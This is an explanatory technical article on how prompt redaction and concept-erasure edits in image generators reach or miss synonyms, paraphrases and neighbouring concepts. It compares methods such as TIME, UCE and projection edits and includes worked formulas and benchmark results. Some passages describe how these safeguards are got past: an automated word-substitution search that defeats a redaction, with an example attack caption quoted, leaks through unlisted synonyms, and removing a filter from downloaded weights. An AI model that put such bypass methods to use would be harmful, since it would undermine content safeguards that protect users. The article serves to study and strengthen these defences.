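# How far a targeted prompt redaction generalizes to paraphrases and neighboring inputs

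## What prompt redaction is and what its radius means

A prompt redaction is a change to a trained AI model, or to a filter in front of it, that stops chosen inputs from producing particular content. Its developers usually work from a short list of wordings, but users can ask for the same thing with a synonym, a misspelling, a foreign word or a description. Many harmless requests also closely resemble the blocked one. How far a redaction extends beyond the listed wordings therefore determines whether it stops reworded requests and how much it disrupts harmless ones.

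Suppose the owner of an image generator edits it so that the prompt "cat" yields a dog. Most owners would also want dogs from "kitten", the misspelling "catt", 猫 (Chinese for "cat"), and "a whiskered house pet that purrs and chases mice", which describes a cat without naming it. They would want "a small red cat" to yield a small red dog, and "dog" to work as before. The right result for "lynx" is less clear, because a lynx belongs to the cat family, but an owner who only wants to remove pet cats has no reason to lose lynxes too.

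In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made this edit to two openly available generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Z-Image. They trained on 1,000 English prompts built from short templates, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a cat in a garden". For each prompt, they taught the model to draw what the original model drew when "cat" was replaced with "dog". They used an equal share of prompts on unrelated subjects, such as "a teapot on a table", to keep the rest of the model's behavior the same. They tested the edit on new sentences, such as "I spotted a cat near a window", and added Chinese ones for Z-Image.

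Without an edit, Z-Image drew a cat every time. Zheng and colleagues' edit cut that to zero on prompts in the training templates and to one image in 200 on new prompts, half of them English rewordings and half Chinese. A rival edit, modelled on an older method called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), still produced cats in 14% of images on the templates and 52% on the new prompts. The rival edit may have worked on nearly all the English prompts and almost none of the Chinese ones, but the 52% combines both languages, so other splits are possible. The English rewordings that Zheng and colleagues print all contain the word "cat", so the result doesn't show whether their edit also works on prompts that ask for a kitten or a purring house pet.

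### Scope, leaks and spillover

In the example, the intended scope is every input that the owner thinks should stop producing cats, including inputs nobody typed while making the edit. The prompts used to make the edit are a much smaller set, here a thousand template sentences. The inputs whose output actually changes are a third set. Nobody chooses this set directly. It depends on the training and the model's internals, and finding out what it contains usually requires testing.

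The replacement is the harmless input, here "dog", whose output the edited model learns to produce instead of the blocked content. A leak is an input inside the intended scope that still produces the blocked content, as when "kitten" still produces kittens. Spillover is damage to the output for an input outside the scope, as when "lynx" produces a dog or a smeared lynx.

Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, applied the word "redaction" to prompts and called the replacement the "reference conditional". They distinguished redaction from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, usually for privacy. Redaction targets a model's outputs, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. It applies only to chosen prompts, so redacting violent prompts would do nothing about a violent picture that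 a harmless prompt such as "a day in the park" might occasionally produce. Kong and Chaudhuri had changes to a model's weights in mind, since anyone who receives the weights can leave out a filter, but the same questions about reach apply to filters. For image generators, most researchers use the term "concept erasure", which means editing the weights so that the generator no longer draws a chosen object, person, style or kind of content.

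Researchers have to define the intended scope of a redaction themselves, because it can't be determined from the model, and their definitions differ. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) includes synonyms and any expression that leads to the same idea, so erasing "cat" should also erase "Siamese cat". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) arranges concepts in a tree and erases the target with everything below it, including versions with added attributes such as "small red". Everything else belongs to a preserve set. In the benchmark from *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), erasing "cat" should also erase kitten, tabby and British shorthair, but leave tiger, cheetah, lynx and panther intact.

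One edit can fail in both directions at once. With the original Stable Diffusion, Amara and colleagues got recognizable kittens from 100% of their "kitten" images and recognizable lynxes from 94% of their "lynx" images, with an automatic classifier as the judge. Then they erased "cat" with a method called AdvUnlearn. "Cat" itself fell to 19%, but "kitten" stood at 87%, a large leak, while "lynx" dropped to 74%. (No dogs came into it. Where a method needed a replacement, they gave it an empty prompt.)

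Such figures need a baseline. The base rate is how often the unedited model produces the content for the same prompt, and the residual rate is the edited model's rate divided by the base rate. Suppose the unedited model produces a cat only half the time when given a description of one. Without the base rate, an edit that had no effect would seem to block the cat half the time.

Work on language models measures failures to block by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to obtain blocked content that succeed. Spillover in these models is mostly over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a blocked one.

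### From the prompt to the output

Which inputs an edit affects depends on how the model processes words. An image generator first passes the prompt through a text encoder, which splits it into subwords and turns it into a text embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model uses. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to place matching texts and images close together. One stray letter can change which subwords the encoder starts from. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains that CLIP's training also favored links between words and visual features over the finer points of language. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues for a more robust encoder, with examples of captions in which only a character or two has changed ("griezly bear").

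The picture comes from a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the embeddings enter through cross-attention layers. In the notation of *Empty SPACE* (2026), two learned matrices turn a text embedding c into a key, k = Wₖc, and a value, v = Wᵥc. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query q, and the better q matches k, the more v contributes to that region. The same two matrices multiply the embeddings of every prompt, so changing them to edit "cat" can also alter the result for any embedding that points partly in the same direction. This is one way an edit can affect prompts that nobody specified.

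Developers of language models that answer in text handle unwanted requests largely through refusal training. They give the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust its weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply. They may also put an input classifier in front of the model, which is a separate model that scores each prompt and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Image generators can also have such a filter, which may score either the prompt's words or their embeddings.

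So an owner has several places in which to make the edit:

- A filter stops the prompt before the generator gets it and leaves the generator as it was.
- A change to the text encoder gives "cat" a different embedding.
- A change to the cross-attention weights keeps the embedding and makes the image network respond to it as it would to "dog".
- Retraining the whole network, or a large part of it, lets the change settle wherever it lowers the training error.

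*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of methods for image generators, classifies edits inside the model in much the same way. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Retraining lasts, but according to *TEA* (2026) it is often expensive and may worsen outputs for unrelated prompts, while quick, training-free rewrites of the cross-attention weights can still be bypassed by prompts designed to do so.

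### Near by which measure?

Many kinds of input are related to "cat". *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests an erased concept using its bare name, the name with another word in front, synonyms and nicknames, and short and long descriptions that avoid the name. It also tests similar things that the model should still draw. Other related inputs include misspellings, translations, subclasses such as "Siamese cat", phrases with extra attributes such as "a small red cat", and raw embeddings, which someone who has the weights can feed directly to the image network. Which of these are near "cat" depends on the measure of distance.

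The simplest distance measure is based on spelling and counts the single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The strings "catt", "car" and "bat" are each one step from "cat", while 猫 and "dog" are three steps away, "lynx" is four, "kitten" is five and "a small red cat" is twelve. A spelling radius wide enough to include "kitten" would also include every English word of five letters or fewer.

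Embedding similarity is usually measured by the cosine, which is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way. Xue and colleagues used CLIP to compute it between "dog" and thirty other terms. "Cat" and "puppy" both score 0.9122, so by this measure the replacement in the example is very close to the target. Because their list centers on "dog", the disagreement between measures is easiest to see if the edit is reversed and the owner wants to block dogs. The table lists their similarities and their sorting alongside a count of characters.

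| Input | Character changes from "dog" | CLIP similarity to "dog" | Block it with "dog"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| family dog | 7 | 0.9213 | yes |
| puppy | 5 | 0.9122 | yes |
| cat | 3 | 0.9122 | no |
| pig | 2 | 0.8913 | no |
| wolf | 3 | 0.8734 | no |
| fox | 2 | 0.8724 | no |
| service dog | 8 | 0.8580 | yes |
| hound | 4 | 0.8377 | yes |
| dhole | 3 | 0.7176 | no |

No cut-off in the CLIP column separates the terms to block from the animals to keep. A cut-off low enough to block "hound" also blocks cats, pigs, wolves and foxes, but raising it enough to allow the pig also lets the service dog through. In these rows, every animal to keep is closer in spelling to the redacted prompt than any term to block.

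The last column represents the third measure, similarity in meaning, which depends on whether people would take the two inputs as requests for the same thing. No formula can determine this, so one has to ask people or something that imitates them. Xue and colleagues had a language model draw up both lists. The result looks mostly right, although they keep the dhole, which is a wild dog of Asia. Wei and colleagues instead had human raters judge their indirect prompts. One of their descriptions begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", which is very close in meaning to "dog" but differs from it by dozens of characters.

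A caption's meaning can also change while its embedding barely does. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), changing a color in a caption left an average CLIP similarity of 0.943 between the old and new captions, and changing the relation between things left it at 0.992. These figures compare whole captions, so they aren't directly comparable with the table's figures for single words and short phrases. Still, because such captions have such similar embeddings, an edit aimed at one arrangement of objects may be hard to make without also affecting the opposite arrangement.

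Researchers have also tried other measures of distance. Saha and colleagues use CLIP similarity and a count of attribute changes, by which "a small red cat" is two steps from "cat". *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shortlists neighbors by text similarity, then reranks them by the similarity of their generated images, using ten images per concept. The reranking can change which neighbor is closest.

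The radius of an edit is how far from the edited input, by a stated measure of distance, the edit still takes effect. The number is meaningless without the measure, because a radius of five character changes and a radius of 0.9 in CLIP similarity cover different inputs, and neither covers exactly "everything that means cat". Even with the measure, one number may not be enough, because the radius can differ by direction. For example, the AdvUnlearn edit reduced "tabby" from 99% to 19%, as low as "cat" itself, but did not remove most of the kittens.

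The choice of replacement can also hide part of the radius. If an edit that makes "cat" produce a dog spills over onto "dog", the output is still a dog, so testing "dog" may show nothing wrong. To see how far the change has spread toward the replacement, an owner needs to test nearby words that should yield neither animal, such as "fox" and "wolf".

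## Redacting digits and bird descriptions: an edit whose reach can be calculated

For one simple kind of model, a developer can calculate an edit's radius in advance, without testing. In May 2023, Kong and Chaudhuri used this kind of model to explain their redaction method.

They define redaction as treating one prompt as if it were another. Write c for a prompt, ĉ for its replacement, and p(output | c) for the probability that the original model produces an output when given c. The edited model's probabilities, p′, should satisfy:

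- p′(output | c) = p(output | ĉ) if c is in the blocked set
- p′(output | c) = p(output | c) for every other c

If the developer blocks "cat", the definition requires a perfect edit to leave the output for "kitten" exactly as it was, unless the developer also includes "kitten" in the blocked set, through a list or a classifier that recognizes such prompts.

Kong and Chaudhuri change only the conditioning network, H, which turns the prompt into the numbers that steer the rest of the model. They train a new version, H′, by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The training minimizes this loss:

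L(H′) = average of ‖H′(c) − H(c)‖ over allowed prompts + λ × average of ‖H′(c) − H(ĉ)‖ over blocked prompts

The double bars stand for the distance between two outputs. The loss rises if H′ changes its output for an allowed prompt, or if its output for a blocked prompt differs from the old output for the replacement. The weight λ sets how much the blocked prompts count, so a larger λ favors thorough redaction over keeping the outputs for allowed prompts unchanged.

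In practice, the developer computes both averages over the prompts they have collected. The effect on any other prompt depends on how H′ generalizes, which is hard to predict for a large network but easy for a single matrix.

### What an unseen input inherits

Suppose that a model knows only a few labels, that each label has an embedding, and that H does nothing except multiply the embedding by a matrix M. Let v be the embedding of the label to block, r the embedding of its replacement, and p the embedding of any label to protect. The edited matrix M′ has to meet two conditions:

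- M′p = Mp for every protected p
- M′v = Mr

To leave the protected labels alone, the difference M′ − M must turn every p into zero. Each of its rows must therefore be orthogonal to every p, meaning that their dot product is zero. If there are k labels, with linearly independent embeddings of k numbers each, only one direction is orthogonal to all k − 1 protected embeddings. Call it u. Every row of the difference is then a multiple of u, so the difference equals wuᵀ for some column of numbers w. Putting this into the condition for the blocked label gives w(uᵀv) = M(r − v). Solving for w and adding the difference back to M produces Kong and Chaudhuri's formula:

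M′ = M(I + (r − v)uᵀ / (uᵀv))

Here, I is the identity matrix and uᵀv is the dot product of u and v. The formula fails if uᵀv is zero, which happens when v is a weighted sum of protected embeddings.

Kong and Chaudhuri apply the formula to the labels the model knows, but M′ can multiply any vector x that someone feeds it. The result is:

M′x = Mx + a(x) · M(r − v), where a(x) = uᵀx / (uᵀv)

The term M(r − v) is the full shift from the old output for the blocked label to the output for its replacement. Each input's output moves by that shift multiplied by a(x), which is 1 for the blocked label and 0 for every protected one. For an unseen input, a(x) can be any number, including one that is negative or above 1. Because a(x) doesn't depend on the replacement r, replacing cats with teapots instead of dogs would change the full shift but not the value of a(x) for any input.

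A made-up example with three numbers per embedding shows how much the fraction can vary. Let the blocked input be v = (1, 0, 0) and the protected one (0, 1, 0), which also serves as the replacement. There are now more dimensions than labels, so u is no longer unique. Any u = (1, 0, t) is orthogonal to the protected input. A synonym of the blocked input that the developer didn't think of, s = (0.8, 0, 0.6), inherits a fraction 0.8 + 0.6t of the edit.

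The simplest choice, t = 0, also changes the matrix least. It gives the synonym 0.8 of the edit, which is the cosine between s and v. If the developer protects one more input, that input determines t. Protecting (0.6, 0, −0.8) requires 0.6 − 0.8t = 0, so t = 0.75. Protecting (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead requires t = −0.75. The last column of the table shows the result for an unrelated input, (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to v.

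| Extra input protected | t | Fraction for the synonym | Fraction for the unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.75 | 0.35 | −0.75 |

The blocked input, its replacement and the synonym are the same in all three rows. The two extra inputs both have a cosine of 0.6 with the blocked input, but (0.6, 0, −0.8) is orthogonal to the synonym, while (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with it. Suppose v is "cat", s is "kitten" and the extra input is "lynx". If lynxes differ from cats in the opposite direction from kittens, protecting "lynx" makes the edit stronger on "kitten". If both differ from cats in the same direction, protecting "lynx" also shields "kitten" from the edit, and the prompt "kitten" may still produce the blocked content.

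In the last row, the edited matrix gives the synonym the same output that the original matrix would give (0.45, 0.35, 0.6), so more than half of the synonym's original 0.8 in the "cat" direction remains. In the middle row, the edit overshoots and the synonym behaves like (−0.45, 1.25, 0.6). Whether that produces a good image of a dog depends on the rest of the model. A fraction of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the images will show dogs, because the later layers may respond abruptly to a gradual change.

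Protection can also cause spillover. The unrelated input has zero cosine similarity to "cat", and the simplest edit leaves it alone. But if the developer protects (0.6, 0, −0.8), the unrelated input changes by three-quarters as much as "cat" does. No matrix can leave both extra inputs unchanged while moving v, because they add up to (1.2, 0, 0), a multiple of v.

The protected examples therefore determine the radius as much as the blocked one does. Two developers may both report that they redacted "cat" and replaced it with "dog", but their edits may affect "kitten" quite differently. Nobody could tell which edit had which effect without seeing the developers' lists of protected inputs.

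### Ten digits

Kong and Chaudhuri tried the exact formula on a small GAN (generative adversarial network), an older type of image generator trained against a second network that learns to spot fakes. They had trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it took one of ten labels as its prompt. They redacted 0, 1, 2 and 3 by replacing each digit c with 9 − c, so that a request for 0 would produce a 9.

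Redacting several labels at once means finding a separate u for each and adding up the changes. In this type of model, a label's embedding is a list of ten numbers with a single 1 in the label's own position, so the formula replaces the column of M for 0 with a copy of the column for 9, and likewise replaces the columns for the other three redacted digits. The sample images show the right replacements for the four redacted digits and no change in the other six. The paper gives no error rate, but little could go wrong, because the edited model's calculation for "0" is the same as the original's for "9".

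The experiment confirms the formula but doesn't test how far the edit generalizes, because the ten labels have no synonyms. The closest thing to an unseen input would be a blend, such as an embedding that is half "0" and half "5", which would shift by half as much as "0" does when it is redirected to "9".

### Captions of birds

Captions are a better test because people can word them in many ways. Kong and Chaudhuri used DM-GAN, a 2019 model that draws birds from English captions in three stages, each with its own conditioning network. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs of this sort, so the results are now useful mainly as a record of how an early redaction handled new wordings. The conditioning networks aren't linear, so the exact formula doesn't apply. Kong and Chaudhuri instead trained replacement networks with the loss above, using only captions. This took about half an hour on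 one graphics card, while training the original model takes more than a day.

The captions came from a collection of bird photographs with ten descriptions each, split into 88,550 captions for training and 29,330 for testing. The blocked set contained every caption with certain words, and each caption's replacement was the same text with those words swapped. For example, the replacement for "this bird has wings that are blue and has black feet" described white wings instead. The table gives the size of each blocked set and three scores for the basic version of the method.

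| Blocked words | Replaced with | Training / test captions | Image score | Caption score | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long beak, white belly | short beak, black belly | 10,377 / 3,369 | 70.5% | 83.6% | 50.1% |
| blue wings, red wings | white wings | 732 / 303 | 68.6% | 71.7% | 58.4% |
| blue | red | 6,113 / 2,175 | 81.3% | 89.7% | 66.2% |
| yellow, red | black | 29,514 / 9,319 | 65.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% |

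All three scores compare the edited model's image with what the replacement caption should produce:

- The image score is the share of images that look more like the original model's picture for the replacement caption than its picture for the blocked caption, as measured by the features of an image classifier.
- The caption score is the share that match the replacement caption better than the blocked one, according to a pair of networks that compare images with text.
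- The retrieval score is the share that match the replacement caption better than 100 random captions of other images.

"Yellow, red" was the hardest case, because it covered a third of all captions. Kong and Chaudhuri improved on the basic version by giving the first conditioning network more capacity, fixing part of its output and raising λ from 1 to 3 during training. These changes brought the scores to 72.2%, 84.2% and 49.2%, compared with 0%, 6.0% and 13.5% for the unedited model. For comparison, they also adapted Rewriting, an editing technique for GANs without text prompts, to the bird model. It scored at most 33.0%, 39.7% and 5.0%, and its images were blurry.

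The test captions were new sentences containing the old words. On these captions, the best "yellow, red" edit still left more than a quarter of the images closer to the original picture than to the replacement. The scores only compare each image with those two pictures and don't measure whether a bird is yellow. A mostly black bird with a yellow throat could pass, so the scores can't be used as leak rates.

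Because the blocked captions are chosen by exact words, a caption that calls a bird "golden" without using the word "yellow" is not blocked. If such a caption is in the training data, the loss trains the new network to keep drawing the golden bird as before. The developer has then accidentally protected a synonym, which causes a leak more directly than protecting a close neighbor does in the three-number example.

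Kong and Chaudhuri didn't test synonyms in the main experiments or the appendices. The closest they came was an automated search for captions that would defeat the edit. The search starts from a blocked caption, picks a random position, tries 32 random words from the model's dictionary there, and keeps the word whose image best matches the original blocked caption. It does this 16 times. An attack succeeds if the final image matches the original blocked caption better than the replacement caption.

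The search succeeded on 35.5% to 65.7% of prompts against their method, and on 81.1% to 97.4% against Rewriting. Some images meet the criterion for success before the search changes a word, so these rates should be compared with a baseline. The caption score is the percentage of images that match the replacement better, and subtracting it from 100% gives the baseline, listed as "before" in the figures below.

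| Blocked words | Kong and Chaudhuri's edit, before → after search | Rewriting, before → after search |
|---|---|---|
| long beak, white belly | 16.4% → 50.3% | 48.6% → 92.8% |
| blue wings, red wings | 28.3% → 65.7% | 84.9% → 97.4% |
| blue | 10.3% → 35.5% | 39.8% → 81.1% |
| yellow, red | 23.0% → 59.9% | 60.3% → 95.5% |

The search raised the failure rate of Kong and Chaudhuri's edit by 25 to 37 percentage points. For "yellow, red", the increase was 37 points, about the same as Rewriting's 35. Much of their edit's lead in robustness therefore comes from its being better before the search, and only some from a smaller increase in failures under the search.

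The search tests whether any string of words can push the image back toward the blocked caption, even if the string makes no sense or changes the caption's meaning. The appendices print six successful attacks on the "yellow, red" edit, and all six keep the blocked color word. For instance, "this bird is golden yellow with a black head" became "through mahogany wingtip golden yellow bed a black head". In these examples, the edit failed on a word it had trained on because the surrounding words had changed. The examples don't show whether someone could get a yellow bird by asking for a "golden" or "lemon-colored" one. Later researchers have built much stronger searches.

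In another small test of reach, Kong and Chaudhuri redacted voices from a speech generator, which turns a recording's spectrogram (a chart of its pitches over time) into sound. Using four to six minutes of speech from each of five speakers, they trained it to render those speakers in the voice of the woman it had originally learned from. They then tested it on passages it hadn't seen. A classifier still recognized the four women's voices in 0% to 16% of clips, depending on the speaker and the version of the method. For the one man, the figure was 29% to 52%, even though his test clips came from the same chapter as his training clips. His voice was presumably the furthest from the replacement, but with only one man in the experiment this is a guess.

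### The same calculation inside an image generator

Kong and Chaudhuri wrote that their method doesn't easily adapt to some networks, including those with complex cross-attention. But the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers work much like M in the digit example, so a developer can calculate new ones directly, without training. Researchers call this a closed-form edit.

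Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced an early version called TIME. They wanted to change a model's default assumptions, for example so that "a pack of roses" would produce blue roses, but the mathematics also works for redaction. In the notation used above, with W for the old matrix and W′ for the new one, TIME minimizes:

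‖W′v − Wr‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

λ penalizes any change to the matrix, and there is no list of protected inputs. (Kong and Chaudhuri's λ has the opposite effect, since it gives weight to the redaction.) For a single embedding, the solution gives an input x the fraction vᵀx / (λ + vᵀv), which depends only on how far x points in the direction of v, as in the example with t = 0.

Orgad and colleagues made 104 edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog". For each edit, they tested five related prompts that should also change, including "a puppy" and "a bulldog", and five neighbors that shouldn't, including "a cat" and "a wolf". They used CLIP to judge the images. The edit worked in 88.1% of images for the prompt used to make it and 69.0% for the related prompts. The neighbors kept their usual appearance in 68.3% of images, down from 90.1% before the edit. Raising λ protected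 more neighbors, but the related prompts then changed less often. Adjusting λ can widen or narrow the edit's reach, but it can't include puppies and exclude wolves if both lie in the same direction.

A list of protected inputs gives the developer more control. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, added one to make the method known as UCE. It minimizes:

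‖W′v − Wr‖² + the sum of ‖W′p − Wp‖² over all protected p

The solution requires inverting a matrix N, the sum of vvᵀ and all the ppᵀ. To make N invertible, Gandikota and colleagues also protect every coordinate direction of the embedding space, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to N. An input x then receives the fraction vᵀN⁻¹x of the edit.

This least-squares solution compromises between the demands, so the blocked input may get less than the full edit and the protected ones may get some of it. The three-number example shows this when the multiple of the identity matrix is 0.1, the value Orgad and colleagues used for λ. If the developer protects (0.6, 0, −0.8), the blocked input gets 0.87 of the edit, the protected neighbor 0.07 and the synonym 1.04. If the developer protects (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead, the synonym's fraction falls to 0.36 and the other two don't change. The results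 are less extreme than the exact ones, but the large difference between the two cases remains.

Protecting some inputs can also protect others that aren't on the list. Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of ten artists while protecting varying numbers of other artists, then measured interference with the styles of 100 artists they had neither erased nor protected. The interference almost vanished once they protected 500 or more. This is good for neighboring inputs, but it suggests that the same mechanism could also shield paraphrases of an erased name, which the experiment didn't examine.

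Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), proved that UCE's compromise can do real damage. If a protected input is similar enough to the blocked one, by a measure of similarity that takes N into account, the edit must move it by a corresponding amount. Their own method goes back to the exact condition that protected embeddings don't move at all. It has two steps:

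1. Choose a replacement by projecting the blocked embedding onto the space spanned by one or more harmless concepts. With a single concept, the developer can simply use that concept as the replacement, as in UCE.
2. Remove from v everything that lies in the span of the protected embeddings, and use what is left as u.

That choice of u makes the smallest change to the matrix that satisfies both conditions. In the three-number example, it gives t = 0 when (0, 1, 0) is the only protected input.

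Zhang and colleagues tested the method by erasing ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. On average, a classifier recognized the target in 85.9% of images before the edits and 0.8% afterwards, compared with 7.8% after UCE. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 percentage points, against 6.7 for UCE. They report no tests on synonyms of the erased names, so it's unclear whether the stricter protection weakened the edit's effect on them.

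If the edit leaves protected embeddings unchanged, accuracy on the other objects shouldn't have fallen. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the text encoder, which adds information about each word's position and the words around it before the embedding reaches the edited matrix. The vector for "church" in a full sentence therefore differs slightly from the one on the protected list, so the edit changes it slightly. The blocked word's vector also varies from sentence to sentence. When they edited FLUX, a newer generator, at an earlier layer where this mixing hasn't happened yet, the average loss was only 0.6 points.

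It also matters which word the developer edits. When Zhang and colleagues used UCE to replace "golf ball" with "sphere", 56% of the images for "golf ball" still showed golf balls. UCE aligns only the last token of a phrase, so the edit replaced only "ball". The model then drew something like a "golf sphere", which still looked like a golf ball because most of the meaning was in the word "golf".

The choice of replacement also mattered. When "factory" replaced "church", the classifier still detected churches in 12% of FLUX's images, compared with 3% when the replacement combined "tower" and "factory". The fraction a(x) would be the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from where the edit sends the input.

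An edit can exactly protect only a limited number of independent concepts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPEED* that the number of directions left for the edit is the dimension of the embedding space minus the number of independent directions among the protected embeddings. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses embeddings of 768 numbers, so protecting 768 independent concepts would leave no direction for any edit. Developers get around this by also allowing edits along directions in which the protected embeddings are weak, but these edits partly affect the concepts they meant to protect.

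Li and colleagues try to keep the protected list short. They first calculate an edit with no protected list, then work out how far it would move each candidate for protection, a distance they call the prior shift. They protect only candidates whose shift is above average. This is the calculation of a(x) applied to a real generator, and it doesn't require generating any images. For a single blocked concept, it ranks the candidates by the square of their dot product with v. The protected concepts are therefore those most aligned with the target, and a synonym mistakenly included among the candidates would be among the first protected.

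The effects of repeated edits accumulate. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) builds on *SPEED*'s exact-style protection and describes sequences of 100 edits to Stable Diffusion 1.5. UCE and a related closed-form method, RECE, removed their targets most thoroughly of the methods compared, but the concepts they were supposed to retain collapsed.

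A single edit can harm concepts that a person wouldn't expect it to affect. When Zhang and colleagues erased "cassette player" from FLUX, they checked seven other classes, including "loudspeaker" because it is also audio equipment. Recognition of loudspeakers rose from 93% to 95% with UCE and to 96% with their own method. Volleyballs have little to do with cassette players, yet their recognition dropped the most under both methods, from 39% to 26% with UCE and to 35% with their own. The paper describes the seven classes as outside the protected set in one place and inside it in another, so we can't tell from these figures how well either method preserves unprotected concepts.

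## Erasing one concept at a time: which neighbors are lost

Checking seven classes after a single edit isn't enough to tell whether the lost volleyballs were a fluke. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern by erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time and testing the same 25 concepts after each edit. They then repeated some of the edits with different replacements.

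Their edits work by fine-tuning, which means training the existing network a little further. At each step of drawing a picture, the network predicts the noise to remove. Write ε(x) for the original network's prediction given the prompt x, and ε′(x) for the edited network's prediction from the same unfinished picture. If e is the prompt to erase, r its replacement and n a neutral prompt, the training minimizes:

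‖ε′(e) − ε(r)‖² + ‖ε′(n) − ε(n)‖²

The first term makes the model treat the erased prompt like the replacement, r. The second keeps the output for the neutral prompt, n, unchanged. Many methods use the same generic text for both r and n, either "a photo" or an empty prompt. No formula gives the fraction of such an edit that carries over to "lynx" or "kitten", so researchers have to measure it.

### The NetFive test

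Bui and colleagues built a test set called NetFive from 25 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They divided the classes into five groups, each with one main concept and four related concepts. To find the related concepts, they generated 500 images of the main concept and counted how often each other class appeared among an image classifier's top ten predictions.

| Main concept | Relatives, with the number of images (out of 500) in which the classifier listed them |
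|---|---|
| English springer | Clumber spaniel 315, English setter 160, Blenheim spaniel 45, Border collie 39 |
| Garbage truck | moving van 244, fire engine 188, ambulance 97, school bus 33 |
| French horn | bassoon 327, trombone 210, oboe 199, saxophone 38 |
| Church | monastery 445, bell cote 274, dome 134, library 17 |
| Cassette player | Polaroid camera 78, loudspeaker 51, typewriter keyboard 19, projector 9 |

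A bell cote is a small housing for bells on a roof. These counts are another measure of distance, based on how similar the pictures look to a classifier.

After each edit, Bui and colleagues generated 500 images for each concept and recorded how many had the right class among the classifier's top five guesses. The spillover from erasing concept e onto concept j is the drop in that detection rate:

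Δ(e, j) = rate for j before the edit − rate for j after erasing e

Erasing "English springer", with the empty prompt as the replacement, cut its detection rate to zero and sharply lowered the rates for the other four dogs. The rates for most of the trucks, instruments, buildings and devices changed little. Bui and colleagues found the same pattern across the set, and describe it as a graph in which each concept is strongly linked to only a few others. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity", which have no closely related concepts in NetFive, had little effect on most of the 25 concepts in the set.

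Erasing one concept can also harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. Spelling distance and cosine similarity are the same in both directions, so neither can predict this asymmetry on its own. Some asymmetry is expected even in the linear case, because TIME's formula divides by the squared length of the erased embedding and so gives a different fraction in each direction when the two embeddings differ in length.

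### Concepts that any edit can damage

Detection rates for "bell cote" and "oboe" fell no matter which concept Bui and colleagues erased. The unedited model already drew these two poorly. Its detection rates for them were roughly 60% to 80%, compared with nearly 100% for the other concepts, and one of its "oboe" images shows a man but no oboe.

Erasing "English springer" damaged "bell cote" but left "dome" and "library" almost unchanged. All three should be about equally far from a spaniel, so distance from the erased concept doesn't explain the damage. In his lecture slides *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Bui (2025) defines locality as a rule that a closer concept always loses at least as much as a more distant one. The poorly drawn concepts, which he lists separately, break this rule.

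A likely explanation is that every edit disturbs every prompt a little. A school bus is still obvious after losing some detail, but a bell cote that was already barely recognizable becomes unrecognizable. The classifier's confidence scores, which are more sensitive than the detection rate, do show weak effects on distant concepts. When Bui and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector" instead of "bell cote" and "oboe". This suggests that a concept's vulnerability comes from how well a particular model draws it.

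So whether an input is lost depends on how far the edit moves it and on how far it could move before the picture became unrecognizable. The volleyballs, which the unedited FLUX already drew poorly, may be another example of a concept that could tolerate only a small move. Because this tolerance varies, no single boundary separates damaged inputs from safe ones, even if its radius can differ by direction. An owner who tests only concepts the model draws well will underestimate the spillover.

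Measuring spillover as a difference in detection rates also understates the harm to weak concepts. A drop of 30 percentage points removes half the detections of a concept that started at 60%, but only 30% of the detections of one that started at 100%.

### How the replacement changes the damage

For one concept in each group, Bui and colleagues repeated the edit with seven replacements: a synonym, two close relatives, a general term, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The table gives examples for "garbage truck" and the general result for each type of replacement.

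| Replacement | Example | Effect on the erased concept | Damage to other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | waste collection vehicle | weakest erasure | least |
| Close relative | moving van, school bus | erased | little |
| General term | truck | mostly erased | relatives still drop |
| Unrelated concept | an object from another group | erased | more |
| Empty prompt | (no text) | erased | about the same as for an unrelated concept |

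Replacing a concept with a more general term erased it slightly less than the alternatives did. The reported figures, apparently drops in detection, are 83% for replacing "garbage truck" with "truck", 91% for "French horn" with "musical instrument horn", and 78% for "cassette player" with "audio device".

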